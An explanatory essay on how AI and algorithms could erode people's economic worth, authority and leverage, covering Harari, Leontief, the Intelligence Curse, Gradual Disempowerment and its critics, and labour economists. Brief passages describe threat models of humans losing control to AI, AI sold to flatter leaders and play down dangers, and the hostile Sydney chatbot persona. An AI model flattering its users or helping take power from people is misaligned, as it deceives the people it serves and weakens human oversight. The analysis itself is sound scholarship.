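# How algorithms could reduce people's economic worth, personal authority and indispensability

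## Three ways people could come to matter less

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning information into a result. Here, an algorithmic system means any software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions, whether it follows fixed rules or uses a model that has learned from data. Shift-scheduling programs and AI agents are both examples. People have argued for about two centuries over how machines affect jobs. As software has moved from calculation into driving, diagnosis and lending, the argument has widened to include whether people would still matter to the economies and states they live in, and whether they would still run their own lives.

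Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, gave the wider worry its best-known form in *Homo Deus*, a book that appeared in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. He describes three threats. Cruz (2019), in *A frightening world of tomorrow*, a newspaper column about the book, lists them in roughly these terms:

1. People lose their economic and military usefulness, so economic and political systems stop attaching much value to them.
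2. Those systems still find value in people collectively, but no longer in unique individuals.
3. Some unique individuals keep their value, but they form a new elite of upgraded superhumans, and most of the population does not belong to it.

### What each threat involves

The first threat rests on a claim about why modern states look after their populations. In a Carnegie Council talk named after his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) called the nineteenth and twentieth centuries the ages of the masses. In that period, almost every advanced country, including Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, built schools, hospitals and sewers for ordinary people. Harari argues that they did so because rulers needed millions of healthy, literate soldiers and factory workers. People can be called indispensable in this sense when an economy, army or state needs them and cannot do well while neglecting them.

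Harari argues that that condition has already ended in the military, because the best armies now rely on small professional forces, drones and cyber warfare. He asks the reader to imagine two drones in combat, one of which is slower because it must wait for a human operator's permission to fire. He expects civilian work to follow, with a few elite medical researchers, for instance, in place of today's vast numbers of general practitioners.

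When people stop being indispensable, they also lose leverage, the power to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as labour, taxes, military service or votes. Cruz quotes Harari's example of the millions of people who drive taxis, buses and trucks. Today they can unionise, strike, boycott and vote as a bloc. If a single algorithm did all the driving, their power would pass to the corporations that owned the algorithm.

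Harari does not apply this reasoning consistently. In the same talk he said he was not much worried about the Swedes, since a country with a welfare tradition would probably tax its big companies and pay people an income. He worried about textile workers in Bangladesh, because no American government would tax Google to support them. If Sweden would keep supporting people it does not need, usefulness cannot be the only reason states look after people.

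The second threat is to individual authority, a person's power to make the decisions that shape their own work and life and to contest the decisions that others make for them. Harari says medieval Europeans looked to God and scripture for answers. Humanism, in his account, moved the source of authority inside each person, so that voters decide who rules and customers decide what is a good car. He thinks authority is now moving again, to data and the companies that process it. His everyday example is a driver who trusts her instinct over the navigation app, ends up in a traffic jam, and chooses to follow the app next time. The app only has to be better than she is on average for this to happen, but Harari also makes the much stronger claim that algorithms could come to know us better than we know ourselves.

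His other example is a bank that refuses a loan and cannot explain why, because its software found a pattern in past defaults that no employee can follow. The applicant can neither influence the decision nor contest it. This can happen to someone with a secure, well-paid job, so the second threat does not depend on the first. The example also shows how people can remain valuable collectively, as a source of data, because predictions about one person draw on the records of millions. Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus*, a wiki page of excerpts from the book, includes a passage where Harari calls personal data probably the most valuable resource most humans still have to offer.

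The third threat comes in two versions. In the biological one, medicine turns from healing the sick to upgrading the healthy. *Death Is Optional*, a conversation between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2015), contrasts healing, which is meant to bring everybody up to a common norm, with upgrading, which has no such norm and so favours whoever can pay. In the other version, a tiny elite owns the algorithms and collects the income that used to go to workers. This version needs only software and property law, whereas the biological one depends on enhancements that nobody can yet make, and Harari said that extreme inequality could arrive without any bioengineering. He also allowed that the owners might lose out in turn if the law one day let an algorithm hold property as a corporation does.

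Harari calls the people who lose out the "useless class". *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an extract from the book, describes them as unemployable rather than merely unemployed. He later narrowed the label in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020), saying that he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to friends and family. He added that it is much worse to be irrelevant than exploited. He did not explain why, but one reason may be that exploited workers still have leverage because they can withhold their work.

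*Planet of the Apps* (2016), the Financial Times review of the book, notes that Harari presents his scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies. He closed the Carnegie Council talk by saying that he had offered no forecasts and that people could still choose otherwise, citing North and South Korea, which did very different things with the same electricity. Yet when he took questions that morning, he said he would stand behind one prediction, that AI will fundamentally change the job market this century. He therefore expects the pressure on work and thinks the useless class could follow.

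### Why no human ability would be safe

People have feared mass unemployment from machines before, and new occupations appeared each time. Harari accepts this record but denies that it amounts to a law of nature. His argument has three steps:

1. Organisms are algorithms. Every animal, humans included, is an assemblage of organic algorithms that natural selection has shaped.
2. Calculation does not depend on the material that carries it out. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
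3. There is therefore no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things which non-organic ones will never replicate or surpass.

The second step is hard to dispute where only calculation is involved. The argument depends mostly on the first step, which Harari states as the current scientific view without much defence. A critic can reply that people also have experiences, which may not be calculations. Harari's answer does not require him to refute this. He told Kahneman that computers were very far from consciousness and might never reach it, but that armies and businesses need intelligence and can do without consciousness.

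Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion is only about what is possible in principle. It doesn't establish when machines could do a job or how much they would cost, and a machine that costs twice as much as a worker does not displace the worker. The conclusion also doesn't cover cases where customers are paying specifically for a human to do something, as people do when they watch athletes compete.

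Harari also has a more practical argument, which seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of what organisms are. To replace a worker, a machine only has to match the narrow set of skills the job uses, not everything a person can do. A robot hunter-gatherer would need to shape flint, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and dress wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist uses a much narrower range of skills, and Harari reckons that 99 per cent of human qualities are redundant for most modern jobs. A taxi passenger, for example, wants a quick, cheap journey and doesn't need the driver's other abilities.

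People displaced by narrow machines could still move to other kinds of work, as farm workers moved into factories and factory workers into shops. So Harari adds two claims. The first is that those earlier moves were from one low-skill job to another, while a 50-year-old cashier who must become a software engineer has much more to learn. The second is that new jobs help only if humans do them better than machines. He relies on a 2013 forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne for the scale of the danger, which put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk.

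### Horses, tractors and votes

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, had made a similar case with a simpler comparison between workers and horses, which *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates to 1966. In a 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief wrote that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the role of humans in production would diminish as that of horses did when tractors arrived.

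Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the railway and the telegraph spread. By 1960 about three million were left. An observer in 1900 would have been wrong to expect demand for horses to keep growing just because decades of technological change had only increased it.

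Leontief also explained why cheaper labour would not solve the problem. Farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, but tractors kept improving and horses have to eat. Eventually, according to an essay on the World Economic Forum's site (2015), a horse was no longer worth its feed and care at the margin. For people, the same argument concerns economic worth, meaning what others will pay for a person's work. If that pay fell below the cost of living, someone willing to work might still not earn enough to live on.

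Productivity figures can hide such a decline. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that the harvest per horse rose steadily while tractors replaced horses. Calls per telephone operator also rose as automatic switchboards spread, and would increase without limit as the number of operators approached zero.

Some economists reject the comparison between workers and horses. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, reply to Leontief that humans have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, which horses lacked. If such tasks keep appearing, jobs and labour's share of income can hold up under rapid automation. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, observes that horses basically had one job, and that demand for human labour would reach zero only if no spending paid for human work at any point in the supply chain.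 That condition is very demanding, but workers could lose a great deal of income and leverage long before an economy met it.

The standard objection is that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. Leontief raised it himself in 1979, writing that humans "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", and in 1983 he joked that horses with a vote would have secured a very different outcome. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own the machines that replace them, vote themselves a share of the proceeds or, if all else fails, revolt. Alaskans did something similar to the second when they approved a state oil fund that paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

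Each part of this reply has a weakness. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede the weakness about property, citing Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. The fact that humans as a species own capital doesn't help a person who owns none. Revolt may also become harder. Harari told a questioner that surveillance software lets a government control a restive population with far fewer soldiers, and gave Israel's monitoring of Palestinians as his example.

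The remaining protection is the vote. Harari (2018), in an essay for *The Atlantic*, argued that liberty and equality succeeded in the twentieth century because of technological conditions that may not last. If he is right, people have the vote partly because they have been indispensable, and it may not protect them once they no longer are. But if democratic institutions can survive without relying on mass labour, the comparison with horses fails at its most important point.

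### Five things the debate often merges

People could lose at least five separate things, and any of them can change while others stay the same. Writers on this subject easily conflate them, moving from "people will lose their jobs" to "people will be worthless".

Three are economic: whether people have jobs, how much those jobs pay, and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Capital means the assets used in production, such as machines, data centres and software, and the money that buys them. Suppose an economy has ten workers, prices stay constant, and new machines double output.

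| | Before the machines | After, all ten employed | After, two workers dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wage per worker | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| Total wages | 600 | 900 | 880 |
| Owners' income | 400 | 1,100 | 1,120 |
| Labour share | 60% | 45% | 44% |

In the middle column, every worker's wage is 50 per cent higher but the labour share has fallen by a quarter, so it is accurate to say both that workers are better off and that they have lost ground to owners. In the last column, two people have no wage, although the average wage is even higher.

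The labour share can fall while workers' bargaining power grows or almost disappears, so none of these figures measures that power. Suppose the ten workers in the middle column go on strike. If the machines cannot run without them, the strike costs the owners 1,100, up from the 400 it would have cost before. If the machines can run unattended, the strike costs the owners little.

The other two, moral worth and political standing, are not economic. Moral worth is the value a person has regardless of usefulness or wage. Harari warns that people might stop believing in this worth, not that they might lose it. Political standing covers votes, legal rights and a recognised claim on the state's help. Pensioners have full political standing without a job, while some migrant workers earn a decent wage but cannot vote.

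There are four views of how people's economic worth, authority and indispensability will change together. In the most pessimistic, people stop being needed once machines produce the wealth, then lose their political standing because no government or company has a reason to invest in them. Many economists think human work will keep its value, even alongside very capable machines. Others worry that people will stay needed and employed but lose control as software and the organisations that run it take over the decisions. The fourth view is that people can lose their economic role and keep their standing, provided they secure their rights and income by means other than work.

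## The case that people stop being needed and then lose their standing

The most pessimistic of the four views has two main statements. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), bases the view on the incentives of governments and companies. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues more broadly that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. In both arguments, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Some steps can be checked against data, while others are assumptions about machines and institutions that don't exist yet.

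| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace office workers with AI, starting with the most junior | Empirical forecast | Steady junior hiring at firms that use AI heavily |
| AI can replace almost all human work, including rare talent | Assumption about technology | Kinds of work that people go on doing better or more cheaply |
| Income and tax revenue move from workers to AI companies and other owners of capital | Empirical forecast | A stable labour share and tax mix despite heavy automation |
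| Governments and companies look after people mainly because they need them | Empirical claim about history | States that don't need their people's work but still look after them |
| People can no longer outvote or threaten those in power | Assumption about politics | Effective votes, strikes or protests in highly automated countries |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other faster than people can correct them | Assumption about society | Laws or public resistance that reverse a loss |
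| Even rulers and owners lose control (mainly Kulveit and colleagues) | Assumption about institutions | Leaders who keep control of the AI that does most of the work |

### Automation from the bottom of the firm

Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to automate first, because robots lag behind software and small firms have fewer clearly defined jobs. They argue that a company that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed analysts to use them because a laptop, unlike AI, could not carry out a task described in plain English. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any junior employee's work 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent.

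Drago and Laine don't expect most firms to dismiss their juniors at once, because early systems will have faults and layoffs look bad. Instead, firms would hire fewer people and let promotions and departures empty the lowest rank. A recession or a poor quarter would later give them a reason for layoffs, and automation would move up through management until only the top executives remained. In a few firms, the board might replace the executives too, though Drago and Laine describe this stage as their most speculative.

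They also list things that could slow the process, including regulation, sceptical managers, unions, high running costs and a lack of competition. They expect it to affect software engineers sooner than others of the same rank, and to affect senior staff who rely on prestige or personal relationships later.

The early part of this forecast is fairly easy to check. If it is right, junior hiring should fall before layoffs rise, so the overall unemployment rate would not reveal the start of the change. But a fall in junior hiring would not show that the rest of the forecast will come true. AI could take over a firm's simplest tasks, which juniors do, and then stall at work that needs long planning or has no clear measure of success, which Drago and Laine expect to take longer to automate. Firms also find their future managers among their juniors, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors would run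 short of experienced people some years later and would have to resume hiring or automate more senior work.

### Capital as a substitute for talent

In the next step, capital becomes a general substitute for labour, and a company that needs work done buys computing capacity instead of paying a person. At present, a company with money can easily buy factories but struggles to hire exceptional people, because talent is rare and hard for outsiders to judge, and many gifted people care more about their subject or mission than about pay.

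Drago and Laine argue that AI removes each of these obstacles. Anyone who can pay for enough computing power can copy an AI that works as well as a star researcher, so nobody has to search for such talent, and copying lowers its price. An AI mathematician will also work on any proof its owner wants, however dull. A venture capital fund could one day use its money to create hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for founders. People who start with little would then lose one of their main ways to rise, which is being unusually good at something.

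Drago and Laine define labour-replacing AI as AI that does most paid tasks so well and so cheaply that human work has little market value. They mostly assume that AI will reach this point, though they cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as automation nears completion. They think politics may be among the fields least affected, because most people probably want human politicians and politicians set the rules.

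### Why governments and companies invest in people

Drago and Laine give two reasons powerful organisations care about ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, so spending on them earns a return. People can also affect whether those in power stay there, by voting or credibly threatening to revolt. Harari explained state schools and hospitals in much the same way, and Drago and Laine extend the reasoning to companies. Technology companies, for instance, have done their employees' laundry because a programmer might otherwise leave for a competitor.

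AI could remove the return on investing in people if governments and companies came to earn their money from machines. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that lives mainly on income from such a resource, instead of taxing its people's work, is called a rentier state. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. Existing rentier states, from Norway to Equatorial Guinea, have treated their people very differently, so the source of income alone does not decide the outcome.

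The claim that people would also stop being a threat is more speculative. Drago and Laine, like Harari, expect surveillance to make revolt harder, and they add that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. That might explain why revolt would fail, but not why votes would lose their influence. They themselves think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. In an established democracy, their argument is therefore incomplete without some further process that weakens elections or makes voters' wishes too expensive to satisfy.

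They suggest that competition between states could be that process. A government might tax its AI companies and pay everyone an income, but it could then fall behind a rival that spent the money on AI. They draw on a 2024 model by MacInnes and colleagues, in which states have to adopt social structures that let them compete, and new technology changes which structures do so. For example, bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. This example supports the general claim that technology affects how widely rulers must share power, but it doesn't show how large an income a rich country could pay its people before a rival overtook it. The objection to such payments depends heavily on that amount.

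One common rebuttal is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that the demand may survive but that nobody will have a reason to fund the schools. This answer assumes that parents have already lost their income and that the state has lost interest in them, so it isn't evidence that either will happen. Another common rebuttal asks who would buy the output if workers had no wages. Drago and Laine reply that production would serve whoever still had money, such as governments that want territory or owners who want to colonise Mars. Café chains would fail, while landlords and energy companies would prosper by trading with other companies. Such an economy is logically possible, but the owners of every mass-market business would lose heavily during the transition, which gives them a reason to support payments to consumers.

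### A warning sign in state revenue

Drago and Laine propose an indicator that anyone can follow, the sources of government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If ordinary rich countries come to rely on AI companies for revenue as much as these three rely on oil or mining, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold.

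The indicator is useful because it could move before governments cut anything. But the OECD figure covers tax from all companies, including supermarkets and hospitals with large workforces, so it could rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A better measure would separate out companies that earn a lot with few employees. A country without AI companies might also lose income tax without gaining any corporate tax, in which case the indicator could understate the risk to its people. The indicator would also flag Norway, which Drago and Laine praise for spreading its oil wealth. It can therefore show that a state depends less on its people for money, but not that the state has begun to neglect them.

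### Control that people exercise without trying

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of incentives but extend it beyond money. They call a social system aligned when it broadly gives people what they want. Their argument has six core claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
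3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of control in one can worsen the others.
6. If control weakens in all of them together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

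The paper's most useful contribution is probably its distinction between explicit and implicit control. A citizen who votes against the government, or a shopper who boycotts a brand, exercises explicit control. Implicit control needs no such decision. A government that recruits soldiers and police from the population cannot treat their families too badly, and any of those soldiers may refuse an order. Shops stock coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control accounts for most of people's influence over governments and markets, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it. Nobody can test the claim directly for the same reason. Oil states come closest to such a society, but even they depend on human officials and soldiers.

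The paper identifies several pressures that would reduce this reliance on people. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that let AI decide. AI is also easier to scale, since training a human expert takes years while copying a program takes only computing capacity. Employers must pay people a minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, but they face few comparable costs when they use AI.

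The remaining pressure, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, could take effect before the technology is ready. People and firms may stop building skills that they expect machines to take over. For example, students might avoid radiology because they expect AI to read scans. Years later, hospitals would be short of radiologists and have to buy the AI, even if it were no better than the missing doctors would have been.

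All four pressures are plausible, but only evidence can show how strong they are. Competition puts companies that keep human oversight at a disadvantage only where the oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents. That may be true in advertising but not in aviation, and it could change in either direction as systems improve.

### How a loss in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on a healthy state to correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture to correct a bad state, because influence between these systems can spread harm as easily as it corrects it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. The example also partly counts against their argument, because many governments later restricted cigarette advertising and smoking declined. They could respond that the doctors, voters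 and courts behind that correction still had the influence that AI would weaken.

Their better argument is that solving the economic problem can shift the burden onto the political system. If machines took most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI profits, people would still have an income, but they would depend more on the state. The state would also depend less on their work and taxes, so they would lose leverage over the government, while the payments would give it leverage over them. This solution can work only if something other than economic need keeps the government responsive.

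Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so those that ruined a community tended to die out with it. If AI systems also produce, spread and consume culture, harmful ideas could survive without people. The paper gives a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and users found that they could easily bring out the same behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, and the case shows only that a pattern can pass between AI systems through human writing, since people still had to find Sydney interesting enough to write about.

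The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of what happens. If people control 900 of an economy's 1,000 units of spending, and later 2,000 of 20,000, they can buy more than twice as much, but their share has fallen from 90 to 10 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative loss turns into absolute loss only if those resources stay scarce, human income fails to keep up with their price, and no law reserves enough of them for people.

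### Whether the people at the top would lose control too

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this for ordinary people but doubts that it applies to everyone. He separates the argument from the better-known danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users don't want. He asks why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if AI does what its owners want.

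He points out that if wages fell to zero, humans as a group wouldn't lose that income, because it would go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He also notes that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that the dozens of people who run them could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to stop. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even be good, since people often decide badly.

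Defenders of the paper replied in the discussion below Davidson's notes that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend the money. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The commenter thought this history looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. That seems a fair criticism of the example, although later monarchs did give up much of their remaining power without a fight.

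A more important disagreement is about whom the AI serves. The paper's defenders assume that a government's AI will serve the institution, and that individual leaders will end up approving decisions they no longer shape. Davidson asks why those leaders would not notice and change the AI's goals. The defenders answer that an AI loyal to one president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. They add that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by losing control of their AI, and that each leader who accepts pressures the rest to do the same.

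Property rights also matter here, because they depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson says this is already true today. One reply is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may not be able to. People who live entirely on capital or state payments would all be in the pensioner's position.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the case he was criticising and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant dangers, and leaders come to believe the flattery. Rival countries cannot make binding agreements because they will not let each other's AI inspect their systems. He still judged that changes on this scale were unlikely.

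His objection seems strong against the claim that every human would lose control. But it offers most people little reassurance, since he says himself that power could become concentrated among capital owners, executives and officials without anyone staging an AI-assisted coup. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to Drago and Laine's version, because they expect powerful people to stay in charge, at least for a while.

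### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society in which all feedback makes the danger worse and people watch their own decline without organising against it. History suggests that people would resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

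He also doubts that the loss would be what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent", because countries differ. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about before AI reaches a technological threshold, because they expect it to. People who fear losing their place could stop or redirect the technology that would have displaced them.

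The charge that the scenario has no corrective feedback is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural opposition, and explain why they expect these to be mostly temporary. For example, if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. But they do not show that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that this is a large gap. His own evidence is also mixed, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

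Timing may matter more than either side acknowledges, because resistance is likely to work best early, while people's work is still needed. The writers could stop production in 2023 only because studios still needed their scripts. Davidson argues that a gradual danger leaves time to understand it and respond, but the threat is hardest to see early on, when the fewest people have lost anything. Rules that people win early could outlast their bargaining power if courts and voters keep upholding them.

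### The comparison with the aristocracy

Some critics accept that people will lose relative power but deny that this must harm them. They compare it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence to manufacturers and voters, but many remained comfortable because the economy grew and the law protected their property. Most other people gained. Similarly, they argue, humans could own land and shares, trade peacefully with a much richer AI economy, and live well without running it, as many retired people do now. Some add that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight.

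Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Millidge uses the same history to make the opposite point. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. The two readings are compatible because aristocrats lost relative power without losing their livelihoods, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

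The comparison is less reassuring about absolute loss. Aristocrats kept their property under laws that other humans wrote and enforced, and they still had allies and seats in Parliament. They also had a great deal of property to begin with, whereas many people today live on wages and own almost nothing. If their wages disappeared, these people would depend on whatever income the law provided.

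## The case that human work keeps its value

The pessimistic case depends on wages disappearing. Many economists doubt this will happen soon, because automation usually takes over part of a job and leaves people to do the rest. The MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson take this view in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). They are "highly confident" that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and don't rule out machines that exceed every human ability.

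### What happens when a machine does part of a job

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo rejected the comparison between workers and horses. They describe production as a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines. In their model, automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks that people still do, and it can lead to new tasks.

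Suppose a firm's ten bookkeepers each work 40 hours a week and together serve 100 clients. For each client, they spend an hour entering receipts and three hours checking accounts and sorting out problems. The firm charges $30 an hour, all of which goes to wages. It then buys software that enters the receipts for $6 per client. The lower price attracts ten more clients, and later the firm adds half an hour of financial advice for each of them.

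| | Before | Software enters receipts | Ten more clients | Advice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Hours of human work per client | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Bookkeepers needed | 10 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Weekly charge per client | $120 | $96 | $96 | $111 |
| Wages as a share of the charge | 100% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

The firm ends up with almost as many bookkeepers as before, but only because it found new work for them. The lower price alone would save all ten jobs only if a 20 per cent price cut increased the number of clients by a third. That could happen if many small businesses had been unable to afford a bookkeeper, but it is much less likely if most of them already had one.

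The model therefore doesn't guarantee that workers come out ahead. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains that displacement lowers wages, but higher productivity may offset the loss.

The best evidence for optimism is how much new work has appeared in the past. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. They also reject the idea that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. But they concede that new work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old work, and that during the Industrial Revolution working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. New tasks help workers only if employers give them to people rather than AI.

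### Why it matters which tasks go first

Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on whether machines take over the easy or the difficult parts of a job, as well as on how many tasks they take over. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that each worker in it must be able to do. Expertise raises pay because it is scarce and people who lack it can't do the job. If software takes over the easy tasks, everyone left in the job must be able to do the difficult ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the difficult tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

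Their main example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine tasks were both easy to computerise. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
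| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with complicated reconciliations. In stockrooms, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had once required training, leaving clerks to count stock and fill shelves.

To test whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations and identified the tasks that had disappeared or been added. They scored the expertise each task required by the vocabulary in its description, on the theory that expert work needs rare words specific to a field. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise was associated with an 18 per cent rise in wages. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction to required expertise.

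This is good evidence that automation doesn't have to lower both pay and employment in a job, but weaker evidence that it is good for the people who already do the job. There were about half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and the average clerk who remained was probably more skilled, so the 39 per cent rise doesn't mean that a typical clerk got a raise of that size. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of clerks may also have fallen because those who remained became productive enough to meet all the demand.

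Autor and Thompson expect AI to divide software engineering in a similar way. Senior engineers would hand routine coding to AI and spend more time on design, so their pay would probably rise. Junior engineers would lose the programming work that made them valuable, so their pay would fall, but the occupation might grow as people with less technical skill joined it. Drago and Laine expect firms to hire fewer juniors instead. If that happens, Autor and Thompson expect beginners to gain experience in other ways, as doctors do in residencies and pilots do in flight simulators. They don't say who would pay for this training in software, though they think it could thrive if experts remained valuable enough.

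The argument holds only if people still have some tasks to do. It explains how 40 years of partial automation affected wages, but we can't use it to predict whether automation will remain partial.

### AI that helps beginners catch up

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond more directly studied people working with AI. They followed 5,179 customer support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations. As *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes, the company introduced the assistant in stages. This let the researchers compare agents who already had it with those still waiting.

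Agents with the assistant resolved more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best and most experienced gained little, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. The review adds that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. The assistant had probably picked up the best agents' habits and passed them on to everyone else.

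*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports more mixed results from a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved agents' exchanges with customers but did not resolve more of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of support and on how success is measured.

Neither study shows that spreading expertise raises pay in the long run. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, an assistant that lets beginners perform like veterans makes veterans' expertise less scarce, which could lower their wages while opening the job to more people. The partnership between worker and assistant may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson point out that human-computer teams briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone at chess and Go, until computers improved and human help became unnecessary. They suspect the same may be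 happening in customer service.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

If AI saves employers little over the next decade, they have less reason to replace people quickly. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the effect on productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula is simple:

*productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks*

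*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, traces the first number to two earlier studies. One estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and the other that about 23 per cent of such tasks would be worth automating. Multiplying these percentages gives 4.6 per cent of the economy. The 2024 draft put the productivity gain at 0.71 per cent, which implies an average saving of about 15 per cent in the affected tasks. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stresses that this is the gain over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year.

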